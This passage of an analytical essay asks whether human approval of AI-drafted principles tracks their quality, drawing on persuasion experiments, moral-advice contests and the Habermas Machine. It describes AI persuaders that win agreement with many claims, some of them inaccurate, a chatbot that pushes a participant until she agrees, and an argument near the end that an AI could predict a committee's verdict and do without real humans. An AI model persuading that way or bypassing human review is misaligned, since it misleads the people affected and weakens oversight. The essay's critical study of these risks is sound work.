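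The principles about ethics, freedoms and rights had best reproduced people's choices, but they also included most of the principles that the trained model followed worst. Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that models follow specific prohibitions better than abstract ideals. Wording can't be the whole explanation, because the lowest-scoring principle, which was about ethical sensitivity, was worded negatively. The judge, a small language model, may also have had trouble recognizing the more abstract virtues.

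The hospital's panel could therefore choose an excellent text and still see little of it in the software's behaviour. Bell and colleagues checked for this by training models on their constitutions. Klingefjord and colleagues left training for later work, so their participants endorsed cards and comparisons without seeing how a model would act on them.

### When the public writes the statements

Anthropic divided the work differently in a 2023 experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. As Kyrychenko and colleagues describe it, members of the public proposed guidelines and voted on them. Researchers then grouped the chosen guidelines, rewrote them by hand as principles and trained a model on the result.

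Klingefjord and colleagues complain that this method rewards statements that are too vague to guide a model. Their examples include a statement that the AI "should always do the right thing" and a principle to choose the response with the most good qualities. They were promoting a rival method and presumably chose the examples that best supported their case. Still, the examples suggest that people can vote for empty principles even when no AI proposed them.

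## Experiments on moral advice and political persuasion

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three forms of causal failure. An intervention can act on a shared cause of the measure and the goal, on an intermediate step between them, or on the measure itself. Only the first is likely to improve the values. The chatbot that kept asking a participant until she said yes acted on the measure itself, because it raised her approval without changing her card.

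### Better prose, more reasons and a friendlier presenter

Clear prose probably causes both approval and quality. Ratifiers like a statement they can follow, and a drafter who has to write a rule out plainly tends to notice where it contradicts itself. Let C be a draft's clarity, and suppose that

U = C + e₁ and V = C + e₂,

where C and the two error terms are independent standard normal variables. The highest-rated of 100 drafts then has an expected quality of 1.77. Now suppose the proposer edits every draft until its clarity is 2. Expected quality rises to 2 for all of them, so the hospital gains. But the vote no longer helps, because the drafts now differ in rating only through e₁, which is unrelated to quality. The winner's rating averages 4.51, and rating more drafts would raise that figure without improving the principles.

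In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a teacher trains students in general test-taking skills. Before the training, scores on two tests were correlated partly because some students had more of these skills than others. Afterward, scores on one test predict scores on the other less well, even if the students are better off.

Supporting reasons can be an intermediate step between a principle's quality and the panel's approval. A good principle has more reasons in its favor, so its draft lists more of them, and a long list impresses the panel. If the proposer now attaches ten reasons to every draft, much as the hospital's system once added stories, the length of the list stops depending on quality and the panel can no longer use it to judge the principle.

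The third form affects only the rating. Suppose a chatbot presents the drafts and warmly thanks each ratifier for their care, and they respond by adding a point to whichever draft they are reading. The hospital's earlier records would not have shown this effect if every presenter had been equally polite. If the chatbot is friendlier about one draft than about the others, it also changes the ranking.

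### Moral advice from a model that is not trying to persuade

A proposer can write impressive prose and list many reasons without intending to persuade anyone. Several studies have asked people to compare moral explanations written by a model with ones written by humans, usually without telling them who wrote which.

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages. Each pair explained why an act, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, was or was not wrong. GPT-4 wrote one passage and a university student wrote the other. The students were beginners in philosophy, but the researchers chose the best answers from 68 students and used GPT-4's first answer each time.

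People agreed with GPT-4 more often than with the student. With each of the ten pairs scored as +1 for the model, −1 for the student and 0 for no preference, GPT-4's average total was 2.1 for agreement, roughly equivalent to winning six pairs and losing four. Its total was 3.0 for intelligence, 1.2 for virtue and zero for compassion. These differences suggest that raters weren't just giving high marks to whichever passage they liked.

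Aharoni and colleagues controlled for length only loosely. They limited GPT-4 to 600 characters because its original answers were much longer, but its passages still averaged 405 characters, against 324 for the students'. They chose not to match the lengths more closely, in order to preserve the model's natural style. When they later revealed that a computer had written half the passages, 70 per cent of participants mentioned length as a difference, and as many mentioned word choice. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the preference to style. (Length raises the same question about the group statements written by the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator.)

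In the robbery example, the student and GPT-4 both condemn the act. The student says that the robber hurt an innocent man to feed his addiction, while GPT-4 mentions the victim's right to safety and personal autonomy. Someone who prefers one answer is preferring its explanation, which shows little about whose moral judgement is better.

Danica Dillion, Kurt Gray and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the advice column "The Ethicist" for the *New York Times*. According to The Decoder, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and preferred the model's on almost every measure, including moral correctness and trustworthiness, but not for nuance. Scientific American quotes the researchers' conclusion that such models have "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning".

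A team at the Wharton School ran the same kind of contest but tried to remove differences in style. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the team took 20 questions from Appiah's column and gave GPT-4 a sample of his writing to imitate. GPT-4's answers averaged 323 words and Appiah's averaged 343. The judges included 13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi, and these experts preferred GPT-4's advice in 61 of 110 choices. Random choices would produce a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time.

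The model's advantage may therefore be small when it and the human author write in a similar style. Style may not explain the whole difference from Dillion's result, because the studies used different models and dilemmas. It is also hard to say how much of the effect of style is an error, because a clearer explanation of a dilemma is better advice in one respect, just as clearer prose can make a better rule.

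None of these studies measures moral quality separately from the ratings. They show that a panel would probably approve of a model's explanations at least as readily as a person's, which is a finding about approval (U). Maier, a researcher who has studied biases in models' moral advice, told PsyPost that high ratings do not make the advice sounder.

Ratings also depend on who people think wrote the text. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, found that participants agreed less with a judgement if they believed an AI had made it, whether or not it had. Typing errors, length and first-person pronouns affected both their guesses about who wrote a judgement and their agreement with it. The paper's first experiments used GPT-3.5 models and 153 raters, so the results may not hold for the more fluent systems people use now.

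A prejudice against AI authors would make things difficult for an honest proposer. Ratifiers would surely want to know that a machine wrote a draft, so the proposer has to tell them, but telling them can lower their approval for reasons unrelated to the values. If an AI system wrote every draft, the penalty may be about the same for each and leave the ranking unchanged. The penalty matters more when a person, such as a nurse, wrote one of the drafts.

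### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The advice studies measure only approval, so they cannot separate it from quality. In experiments on political persuasion, researchers can record whether people come to agree with a chatbot and also check its factual claims.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) reports three experiments on 76,977 British adults, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. Most then discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and everyone rated the policy again. The persuasive effect is the difference in average final rating between those who had this conversation and a control group that did not.

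The models followed one of eight instructions, chosen at random. Conversations moved opinion by 8.3 points when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible, and by 10.6 points when it was told to present many high-quality facts and pieces of evidence. Other instructions included telling stories and appealing to social norms. Listening at length before arguing and appealing to the other person's moral values, which both had good support in earlier research on human persuasion, did worse than giving no strategy.

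Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to persuade most, which is best-of-n selection with a ratifier model, repeated throughout the conversation. This selection added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of open models that the researchers had trained for conversation. The smallest of these, with 8 billion parameters, went from about 6 points to about 9. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their replies varied less.

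Other factors mattered less than many people had feared, or in a different way:

- Giving the model information about the participant, such as their politics and their stated reasons, added 0.4 points on average.
- Ten times as much computation in a model's initial training went with a gain of 1.6 points.
- Two versions of GPT-4o, apparently of the same size but with different later training, differed by 3.5 points.

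A conversation with a model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. The hospital's panel is therefore less exposed to persuasion if it only reads the drafts than if it can also question the system that wrote them, though the panel also discovers what a draft leaves out by asking questions.

An explicit ratifier model was responsible for only a modest part of these effects. The more persuasive of the two versions of GPT-4o still moved opinion by 11.8 points without a reward model to choose its replies. A hospital therefore could not make its proposer unpersuasive by removing the records of past votes. The result doesn't prove that predicting the audience is unnecessary, because any language model has presumably learned a good deal about what convinces people from its training text and feedback.

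### More claims and less accuracy

Conversations with more fact-checkable claims were more persuasive. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in persuasion claims could explain. They predicted the number of claims from the experimental conditions, such as the model and its instruction, used that number to predict people's final opinions, and compared the result with the best prediction they could make from the conditions directly. By this method, the density of claims explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasion between conditions, and 75 per cent among models with their developers' own training.

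The percentages describe differences between conditions, not between people, so they don't cover most of the reasons why one listener changed their mind and another didn't. The number of claims also leaves much of the reward model's success unexplained. Among the open models, the reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, those would account for about 0.35 of the 2.3 points it gained. That rate comes from comparing instructions and may not apply to other changes, but the reward model seems to have changed some other feature of replies that people respond to, and nobody has identified it.

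Accuracy fell in most of the comparisons where persuasion rose. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under the other instructions. That version was also more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Selection by the reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points.

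The researchers then looked at the 500 conversations whose conditions predicted the greatest persuasion:

| | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in points | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation, roughly | 0.9 | 6.6 |
| Accurate claims per conversation, roughly | 4.7 | 15.5 |

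The last two rows are products of the rows above them. People in the most persuasive conversations read about seven times as many false claims as usual and about three times as many true ones.

A language model with search access fact-checked the claims and counted those scoring above 50 out of 100 as accurate. Two professional fact-checkers rated 198 of the same messages, and their average scores correlated with the model's at 0.84. All of those messages came from the older GPT-4o, so the check is weaker evidence of how well the method judged the newer models, where the largest losses of accuracy occurred.

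Inaccurate claims don't seem to have been what made the models persuasive. Where two conditions had the same number of claims, the one with more inaccurate claims was no more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues also told one model to use invented information, which didn't make it significantly more persuasive. This second result is weak evidence because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Another kind of training, in which open models imitated successful conversations, improved accuracy by 4.9 points and left persuasion about the same, so greater accuracy doesn't always make a model less persuasive.

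The most likely explanation is that a model asked for many facts runs out of reliable ones and continues anyway. The hospital's system could do the same even if it were honest. In trying to explain its draft fully, it may give twenty reasons, six of them unintentionally wrong, and win more votes than a system that gave only five. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is an intervention on the intermediate step, the list of reasons.

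### The same method against expert persuaders

Newer models can be more persuasive than human professionals. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations with human persuaders, AI persuaders or a chatbot that avoided politics. The AI persuaders, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, moved political opinions by 4.6 points more than a group of 56 debaters did, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. Among people who had opposed a policy beforehand, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders.

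The debaters had chosen the issues themselves and been paid to prepare. Forty-three of them returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then made 54 per cent more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which could have been chance.

Limiting the AI's length and speed made far more difference. It normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. A hospital could copy this restriction by giving each draft the same short space for its supporting case. The AI's case would then be roughly as persuasive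 as one from a very good human advocate, who can still change many minds.

Limiting length and speed together does not show which one matters. Long, fast replies contain more claims, but they may also give people less chance to think of objections. Hackenburg and colleagues also don't know why the number of claims predicts persuasion. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a reader cares about, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The third possibility would be the most troubling for a vote on values, because a list of poor reasons would then persuade people nearly as well as a list of good ones.

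People were bad at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with people's feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up, and people felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Across 13 groups of conversations, the total number of claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims explained 75 per cent.

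### From political claims to values

Accuracy is useful in these experiments because it is a part of quality that outsiders can check. Nobody can look up whether Britain ought to adopt a policy, but they can look up whether a statistic in its favour is true. This makes it possible to see agreement rise while one part of the argument's quality falls. (Tasks with right answers, such as programming problems, allow a more complete check on whether people have approved a mistake.)

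It remains a partial measure. The fact-checkers assessed the arguments for a policy rather than the policy itself, and a chatbot can defend a good policy with bad statistics. An argument made entirely of true statements can also mislead by leaving out relevant facts.

The hospital's choice between telling patients a prognosis at once and waiting for a doctor resembles a political issue in some ways, since part of the argument is factual. A proposer might claim that patients who read a prognosis on a screen are more likely to misunderstand it, and the panel could ask for the evidence. If ratifiers are as poor at detecting false claims as the participants were, a long list of such claims could win the vote. The experiments seem to apply fairly directly here, and an obvious remedy is to have somebody check the claims before the panel reads them.

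The rest of the argument concerns how much a patient's right to know should count against the comfort of hearing bad news from a person. Fact-checking cannot settle that, and a proposer has fewer facts to cite. The instruction to appeal to moral values did poorly, which suggests that such arguments may persuade people less. But the participants were discussing policies, on which evidence is plentiful, and a moral appeal might do better where there is little evidence. The advice studies do not resolve this either, since they measured which explanation people preferred and not whether it changed their minds.

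The ratifiers also differ from the participants. Nurses who have watched families receive bad news may resist a bad argument better than strangers recruited online. But knowing more about the issue reduced the AI's lead over human persuaders by less than a quarter, from 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little to 5.4 points among those who knew more.

### Good reasons persuade too

A defender of the persuasive proposer can accept all these findings and deny that they show a failure, because people should change their minds when they hear good reasons. If the software's principles are sound and the panel rates them at 6 because it has not understood them, a proposer that raises the rating to 8 by explaining them has brought approval closer to quality. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that persuasion through information could leave people better informed, especially since much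 ordinary political advocacy is also selective or misleading.

This is correct but incomplete, and it means that a rise in approval is not by itself evidence of Goodhart failure. The useful comparison is how much the same proposer can raise approval for a good draft and for a flawed one. The hospital already has a suitable pair. One draft requires the software to act "in the patient's best interests", and it has the flaw that nine ratifiers later said would have changed their vote. The other adds that the software must never conceal a diagnosis from a patient who asks. A new panel could rate both drafts as they stand, and a second panel could rate them after the proposer has argued for each as well as it can.

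Suppose the first panel gives the sound draft 6.5 and the flawed one 5.5. The second panel's ratings might come out in several ways:

| Ratings after the proposer's case | Sound draft | Flawed draft | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case helps people see the flaw | 8.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| The case works equally well for both | 8.0 | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| The case works better for the flawed draft | 7.5 | 8.0 | −0.5 |

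In the first row, persuasion has made approval a better guide to quality. In the second, the ranking is unchanged, but both drafts now pass a cut-off of 7. In the third, the explanations have made the vote worse than having no vote. The sound draft's approval rises sharply in all three, so a hospital that tested its proposer only on principles it already liked could not tell them apart. The hospital would also need to test many pairs of drafts, with different kinds of flaws, because one pair would prove little.

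None of these studies made that comparison on drafted values, but some of their results bear on it. The 2025 experiments used equal numbers of liberal and conservative positions, and models argued for whichever one the participant had been assigned. The models moved opinion by several points on average, although the positions can hardly all have been right. The 2026 paper cites other research showing that AI can talk people both out of and into conspiracy theories. In its own data, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. This looks more like the second row of the table than the first. However, nobody assigned the accuracy of the claims at random, and people may find it easier to see flaws in a short principle than to spot a false statistic.

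The proposer's case could help the panel more if they also heard the case against the draft. A model instructed to attack the "best interests" draft would probably have mentioned the hidden diagnosis, and it could use the same fluency that wins votes for a flawed draft to expose the flaws. The hospital could test this by adding a third panel that reads equally long cases for and against each draft.

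Waiting before voting might also help. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A panel that voted the same afternoon would have voted when the effect was strongest. But people forget good arguments as well as bad ones, and the follow-up cannot show which kind faded faster.

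## The Habermas Machine, which predicts the vote before it proposes

In the persuasion experiments, a reward model picked the reply that would move a listener furthest towards an assigned position. The Habermas Machine also chooses its words by predicting how people will react, but it is designed to find a statement that a group will endorse, not to argue for a position. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree.

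### How the machine writes a statement

A group of about five people takes up a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

1. Each member has five minutes to write down an opinion in private.
2. A language model with 70 billion parameters reads all the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A smaller model, with 1.4 billion parameters, reads one member's opinion at a time and predicts how that member would rank the candidates.
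4. A ranked-choice rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
5. The machine repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners. The members rank these themselves, and the same rule picks one.
6. Each member criticizes that statement in private. The machine uses the criticisms to write revised statements in the same way, and the members vote again.

At the end, the members choose between the best initial statement and the best revised one. The round takes about 15 minutes. More cycles are possible, but the experiments stopped after one revision.

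The smaller model is a ratifier model in the plainest sense. Tessler and colleagues trained it on rankings from earlier participants, which they split into pairs. It gives each statement a score r, and the predicted chance that a member prefers statement a to statement b is

e^(r_a) / (e^(r_a) + e^(r_b)).

A one-point lead therefore means a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead means 88 per cent.

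The ranked-choice rule, the Schulze method, compares statements two at a time. If majorities rank one statement above each of the others, it wins. When majorities form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, the rule compares chains of victories, and each chain is only as strong as its weakest victory. Near-copies of a statement don't split its vote, which is useful when one model writes all the statements.

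*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier version that chose the candidate with the highest average predicted agreement, so the result depended on how strongly each person seemed to feel. With rankings, a member who seems ten times as upset as the others still has one vote.

### Three people and four statements

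Suppose three members of the hospital's panel discuss when the software should give a prognosis, and the machine writes four candidates:

- A: The software gives a prognosis to any patient who asks.
- B: The software waits until a doctor has spoken to the patient.
- C: The software waits for the doctor, but for no more than a day.
- D: The software shares a prognosis honestly and with care, at a time that suits the patient.

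The prediction model makes one mistake. It thinks the nurse would prefer D to C, when she would prefer C.

| Member | Predicted ranking | Actual ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | B, D, C, A | B, C, D, A |
| Former patient | A, D, C, B | A, D, C, B |
| Patient's daughter | C, D, A, B | C, D, A, B |

In the predicted vote, D beats each of the other three by two votes to one, so the machine proposes D. In a real vote, C would have beaten each of the others by the same margin. The panel never sees C. Its members find D acceptable and approve it, so their ratings don't reveal the mistake.

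Showing the panel several winners helps if another run of the machine proposes C. It helps less if the model tends to overestimate how highly people like the nurse would rate vague wording, because statements like D will then keep winning.

The machine counts every predicted vote equally, but this doesn't guarantee each person equal influence. If the model can only guess at the daughter's preferences, its random guess decides every contest on which the nurse and the former patient disagree. In a later essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), Tessler and other researchers name people who write in non-standard English as one group whose preferences a model may predict badly.

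### How people rated the statements

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and chose one member of each at random to mediate. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for every statement that the group preferred to the machine's. Without a round of criticism, the machine's statement beat the human's 56 per cent of the time. The mediators were amateurs, and professionals might have closed this modest gap.

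The revisions produced a larger difference. In three sets of groups, with 1,692 people in all, members preferred the revised statement to the initial one in 68, 64 and 66 per cent of trials. They might have preferred it only because it came later and they had put work into it. To test this, Tessler and colleagues had 245 new participants write criticisms and then judge statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which had received the criticisms. The participants ranked that version's statements higher, even after the researchers controlled for length.

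This is good evidence that approval depends partly on what a statement contains, because both versions came equally late and followed the same effort. Bakker and colleagues had similarly found that members were more likely to dissent from the result when the researchers secretly left their opinions out of the machine's instructions. If pleasant prose were enough to win approval, those members would have been as satisfied as everyone else.

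Another 155 people, who had taken no part in the discussions, judged the statements from the comparison with human mediators. They rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative, less illogical, better at capturing the majority's view and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. Their ratings showed no significant difference in whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly, included the minority's view or were polarizing.

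In their one-page summary, however, Tessler and colleagues write that outside judges gave the machine higher ratings for "perceived fairness". The judges' answers to the direct question about a fair summary don't support this. The closest support is the finding about the writer's own opinion, but a writer can keep their own views out of a statement and still leave out the minority's. The abstract also credits participants with rating the statements "more informative, clear, and unbiased", but the article reports such ratings from the outside judges.

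Some of the judges' other preferences may also be due to chance. They rated nine qualities, and each additional test makes it more likely that at least one will show a difference by luck. A strict correction for nine tests requires a p-value below about 0.006, and only the result for clarity and informativeness, at 0.001, meets that standard.

### Longer statements

The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the human mediators' 105, although the researchers had encouraged the mediators to write more. Length affected people's rankings as well as their ratings of endorsement and quality. After controlling for length, Tessler and colleagues still found stronger endorsement for the machine's statements. In the main article, they report this result only for endorsement, not for the rankings behind the 56 per cent figure.

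Whether to discount the effect of length depends on its cause. If people prefer longer statements because these have room for more people's concerns, controlling for length hides some of the machine's real advantage. But if people take length as a sign of care, the extra words raise approval (U) without raising quality (V).

A prediction model can turn a mild preference for length into a strong one. Suppose its score for a draft is the sum of three independent parts that vary equally: merit, length and random error. The highest-scoring of 16 drafts will then be about one standard deviation longer than average. If the standard deviation is 20 words, that means about 20 extra words, even though no part of the machine was designed to write long drafts. The measured gap of 21 words can't confirm that this happened, because it is the difference between the machine's statements and people's, not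 between selected and discarded drafts.

Bakker and colleagues compared their prediction model with a rule that always picked the longer statement. The model did better, so its predictions depended on more than length. Still, length bias is hard to remove. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that five high-quality reward models still showed biases related to length, sycophancy and overconfidence despite earlier work on these problems.

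### What selecting on predicted approval adds

According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, researchers removed parts of the machine, compared the results, and found that the simulated election did more than any other part to raise endorsement. In tests of an earlier version on questions that divided a group, Bakker and colleagues found that everyone at least somewhat agreed with the statement in 41 per cent of rounds when a prediction model chose it, compared with 32 per cent when the same language model wrote a statement without that step.

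The election selects for predicted approval, which differs from real approval by the prediction model's error. Calling the predicted approval P and this error E,

P = U + E = V + X + E.

The winner is therefore likely to have a high E as well as a high X, meaning that both the model and the people overrate it. Suppose V, X and E are independent standard normal variables. The winner's expected scores are then as follows.

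| Drafts | Predicted approval | Real approval | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.06 | 2.04 | 1.02 |
| 1,000 | 5.61 | 3.74 | 1.87 |
| 1,000,000 | 8.42 | 5.62 | 2.81 |

A real vote on the winning draft reveals the prediction model's error. With 16 drafts, the machine predicts an approval of 3.06 and the panel gives 2.04. Comparing predicted and actual votes can't reveal the people's own error, because they apply the same mistaken judgement when they vote. Their actual approval still overstates quality by 1.02.

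Prediction can still be useful. If the panel rated 16 drafts itself, the winner's expected quality would be 1.25, slightly higher than if the machine chose from 16. But the machine can evaluate 1,000 drafts in the time the panel needs for a few, which raises its winner's expected quality to 1.87.

This advantage depends on well-behaved errors, and with a prediction model, the search is no longer limited by how fast people can read. The published machine searches very little, though. It chooses among 16 drafts, which is only 1.8 on the scale Gao and colleagues used to measure optimization.

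Larger panels don't solve the problem either. The same model predicts every member's vote, so if it overestimates how much one person will like vague wording, it probably does so for many, and the errors don't cancel out.

There is some direct evidence that these predictions are too coarse to control the result in detail. Bakker and colleagues tried choosing the statement whose lowest predicted rating from any group member was highest. This should have raised the lowest real rating, but it didn't, and statements chosen for their predicted average rating did better even on that measure. The researchers suggest that choosing for the average already helps the least satisfied member. Another possible reason is that the lowest of five uncertain predictions is often low because the model is wrong about that person, so choosing by it may protect someone who had no complaint.

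### Failures without any wish to mislead

Regressional failure is unavoidable here because both errors are present whenever the machine chooses among drafts. Extremal failure could also occur if the machine searches through many drafts or the group becomes large. An honest proposer who took agreement as a sign of good values could build the same machine and get the same results.

Causal failure can occur when the machine revises a statement in response to criticism. Suppose the nurse objects that statement D doesn't cover a patient who asks at three in the morning. The machine could add a rule for that case, or it could add a sentence recognizing that "requests at night call for particular sensitivity". If she likes seeing her concern acknowledged, the prediction model will score both revisions highly, although the second raises her approval without settling how to respond to the patient.

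Tessler and colleagues have evidence that revisions change more than the tone. They estimated how much each person's opinion contributed to the group's statement, using a program that places texts on a line between agreeing and disagreeing with a proposal. People in the minority made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. This suggests that the revised statements included real concessions to the minority, although echoing the minority's phrases might also move a statement along that line.

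The procedure also changes the opinions of the people who ratify its output. Afterwards, the majority's lead over the minority in a group had grown by an average of about eight percentage points, and in one set of groups the share that were unanimous rose from 23 to 39 per cent. People who only read one another's opinions did not converge. In a separate online citizens' assembly of 200 people, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent.

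The statements may have moved people by giving them better reasons, which is what deliberation is for, or they may have leaned to one side and people followed, in which case approval rose because the judges had changed. Tessler and colleagues looked for the second effect in the assembly and found no significant relation between the statements' lean and the direction people moved. But their estimate is imprecise. As the lean goes from one extreme to the other, the share of a group that changes its view could change by anywhere from a fall of about 3 percentage points to a rise of about 25.

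The participants, unlike the machine, have goals that could make a failure adversarial. Tessler and other researchers acknowledge in the later essay that participants might misrepresent their opinions and learn from repeated use how to steer the result. Rankings prevent exaggeration in the vote count, but the machine also reads what people write. Since its revised statements give dissenters more than their share of weight, a participant might gain by pretending to disagree more than they do.

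### Failures the experiments could not have detected

Nearly every outcome in the study is somebody's judgement of a text, so the results would not show a flaw that participants and outside judges both overlooked. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the machine doesn't check facts and that ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed statement. They designed the assembly without the expert testimony that real citizens' assemblies usually hear.

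The participants also never had to apply a statement. Five people can endorse statement D while one of them thinks it lets a patient read a prognosis at midnight and another thinks it forbids this. The hospital could test for this by describing ten patients to each member separately and asking what the software should do for each patient. If 90 per cent of members endorse the statement but their answers agree for only half the patients, they agree on little beyond its wording.

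Members also saw several drafts that had won simulated elections but none that had lost, so they couldn't show that they would have preferred a losing draft. A hospital could test for this by including a randomly chosen losing draft in each real vote. If those drafts won nearly as often as the predicted winners, the prediction model would be adding little.

The final survey came immediately after the discussions. As with the endorsed values cards, nobody knows whether people would have given the same answers a week later.

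Some of this matters less if the goal is only common ground, a term the researchers use in the later essay for propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing them deeply. Someone may also endorse a statement because the process seemed fair. In either case, a high rating is a reasonable measure of a discussion's success. It is a poor measure when a hospital adopts the statement as a rule for its software, because the people who accepted it as a starting point for discussion didn't approve it for that use.

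### Criticism, and plans for larger groups

Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, argues in BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* that the machine optimizes language for agreement and may create only "the illusion of consensus". He objects that the study didn't measure whether people came to respect or trust those they disagreed with. He also worries that people who see a machine as neutral will examine its statements less critically, and suggests testing whether people judge the same statements differently when a human mediator presents them.

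The later essay partly answers this. In surveys after the discussions, participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints, and they almost never reported unwanted pressure. But people can be influenced without feeling pressured. Sætra's suggested test is still needed, especially because Garcia and colleagues found that people agreed less with moral judgements attributed to an AI, which is the opposite of what he fears.

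Other critics object to the goal itself. As *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes them, Volpe argues that Habermas never wanted deliberation to aim at consensus, while Oleart and Palomo Hernández see the machine as a technical fix that takes the politics out of political questions. A common theme is that participants should be able to trace and contest how a system represents them. Showing members the predicted rankings, as the later essay proposes, would be a start. In the prognosis example, the nurse could then have corrected her ranking and so put C in front of the panel.

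The same essay warns that optimizing for endorsement in very large groups "might lead to short, bland statements that say little of substance". Suppose any specific commitment has a 10 per cent chance of being unacceptable to any given person. A group of five will accept it unanimously 59 per cent of the time, but a group of 50 will do so only about 0.5 per cent of the time. A search for something that nobody rejects will then find statements without commitments. The Schulze method is less prone to this problem because it requires only majorities. If 60 per cent of a large group prefer C to D, C still wins.

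The researchers propose dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and then combining the tables in two further stages. People could inspect the result at every stage. But the machine would select on predicted approval at all three stages, which would favor phrases that commit nobody to anything.

Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, search harder than the Habermas Machine does. They represent each person by an "agent", a language model that gives a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Their program builds a statement piece by piece, looking for the one that maximizes the lowest score among the agents. An agent's score is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it gives the pieces.

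They report that the agent who fares worst does better than under the Habermas Machine. Since these agents are models, this alone doesn't show that the people they represent would be happier. The score also depends on length. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so an additional word can't raise the sum. If every word has a probability of one half, 20 words score −13.9 and 40 words score −27.7. Unless the program fixes the length, it will tend to favour brief statements made of predictable words, which resemble the bland ones the essay warns about.

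Blair and Larson also point out that systems such as the Habermas Machine give the language model "a new form of agenda control", because only the statements it generates can be ranked. The machine's makers partly concede this, acknowledging that they prevented it from proposing the same statement twice but did nothing else to make the candidates diverse or representative.

### Replacing the committee with a prediction

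The Habermas Machine infers people's preferences among most of the candidates, as *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes, so people vote only on a shortlist. Some researchers have gone further. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) describes training models to stand in for participants in such a procedure, and *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate for people who lack the time to keep reading and replying.

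In a 2025 exchange, Charlie Steiner and Sophie Bridgers debated whether people would be needed at all. Bridgers and other researchers had argued in a post, *Human-AI Complementarity*, that AI systems would have to keep consulting humans because humans are "definitionally more accurate" than AI about human values. Steiner thought this assumption was convenient for easy questions but wrong for hard ones. He argued that people give different answers in different contexts and may, on reflection, prefer an AI's answer to their own.

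Bridgers agreed that people can misjudge their own values, for instance under time pressure. But she argued that nothing counts as a human value unless humans hold it, so an action that nobody would endorse under the best conditions can't be aligned with human values. She sketched a process for writing a constitution. Selected people answer questions and deliberate, an AI drafts principles and shows how it would apply them, and the people criticize the draft. The AI could also challenge criticisms that contradict what people said earlier.

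Steiner replied that a committee reviewing a proposal is a physical system, so an AI that predicts such systems well could compute the committee's verdict and use it as feedback. If the prediction is accurate, he argued, "actual humans meeting in committee is unnecessary". He added that a real committee is easier to manipulate than one that exists only in the AI's calculations. He considered making people more accurate a doomed plan and thought researchers should look for an account of human values that holds up even though people are inconsistent.

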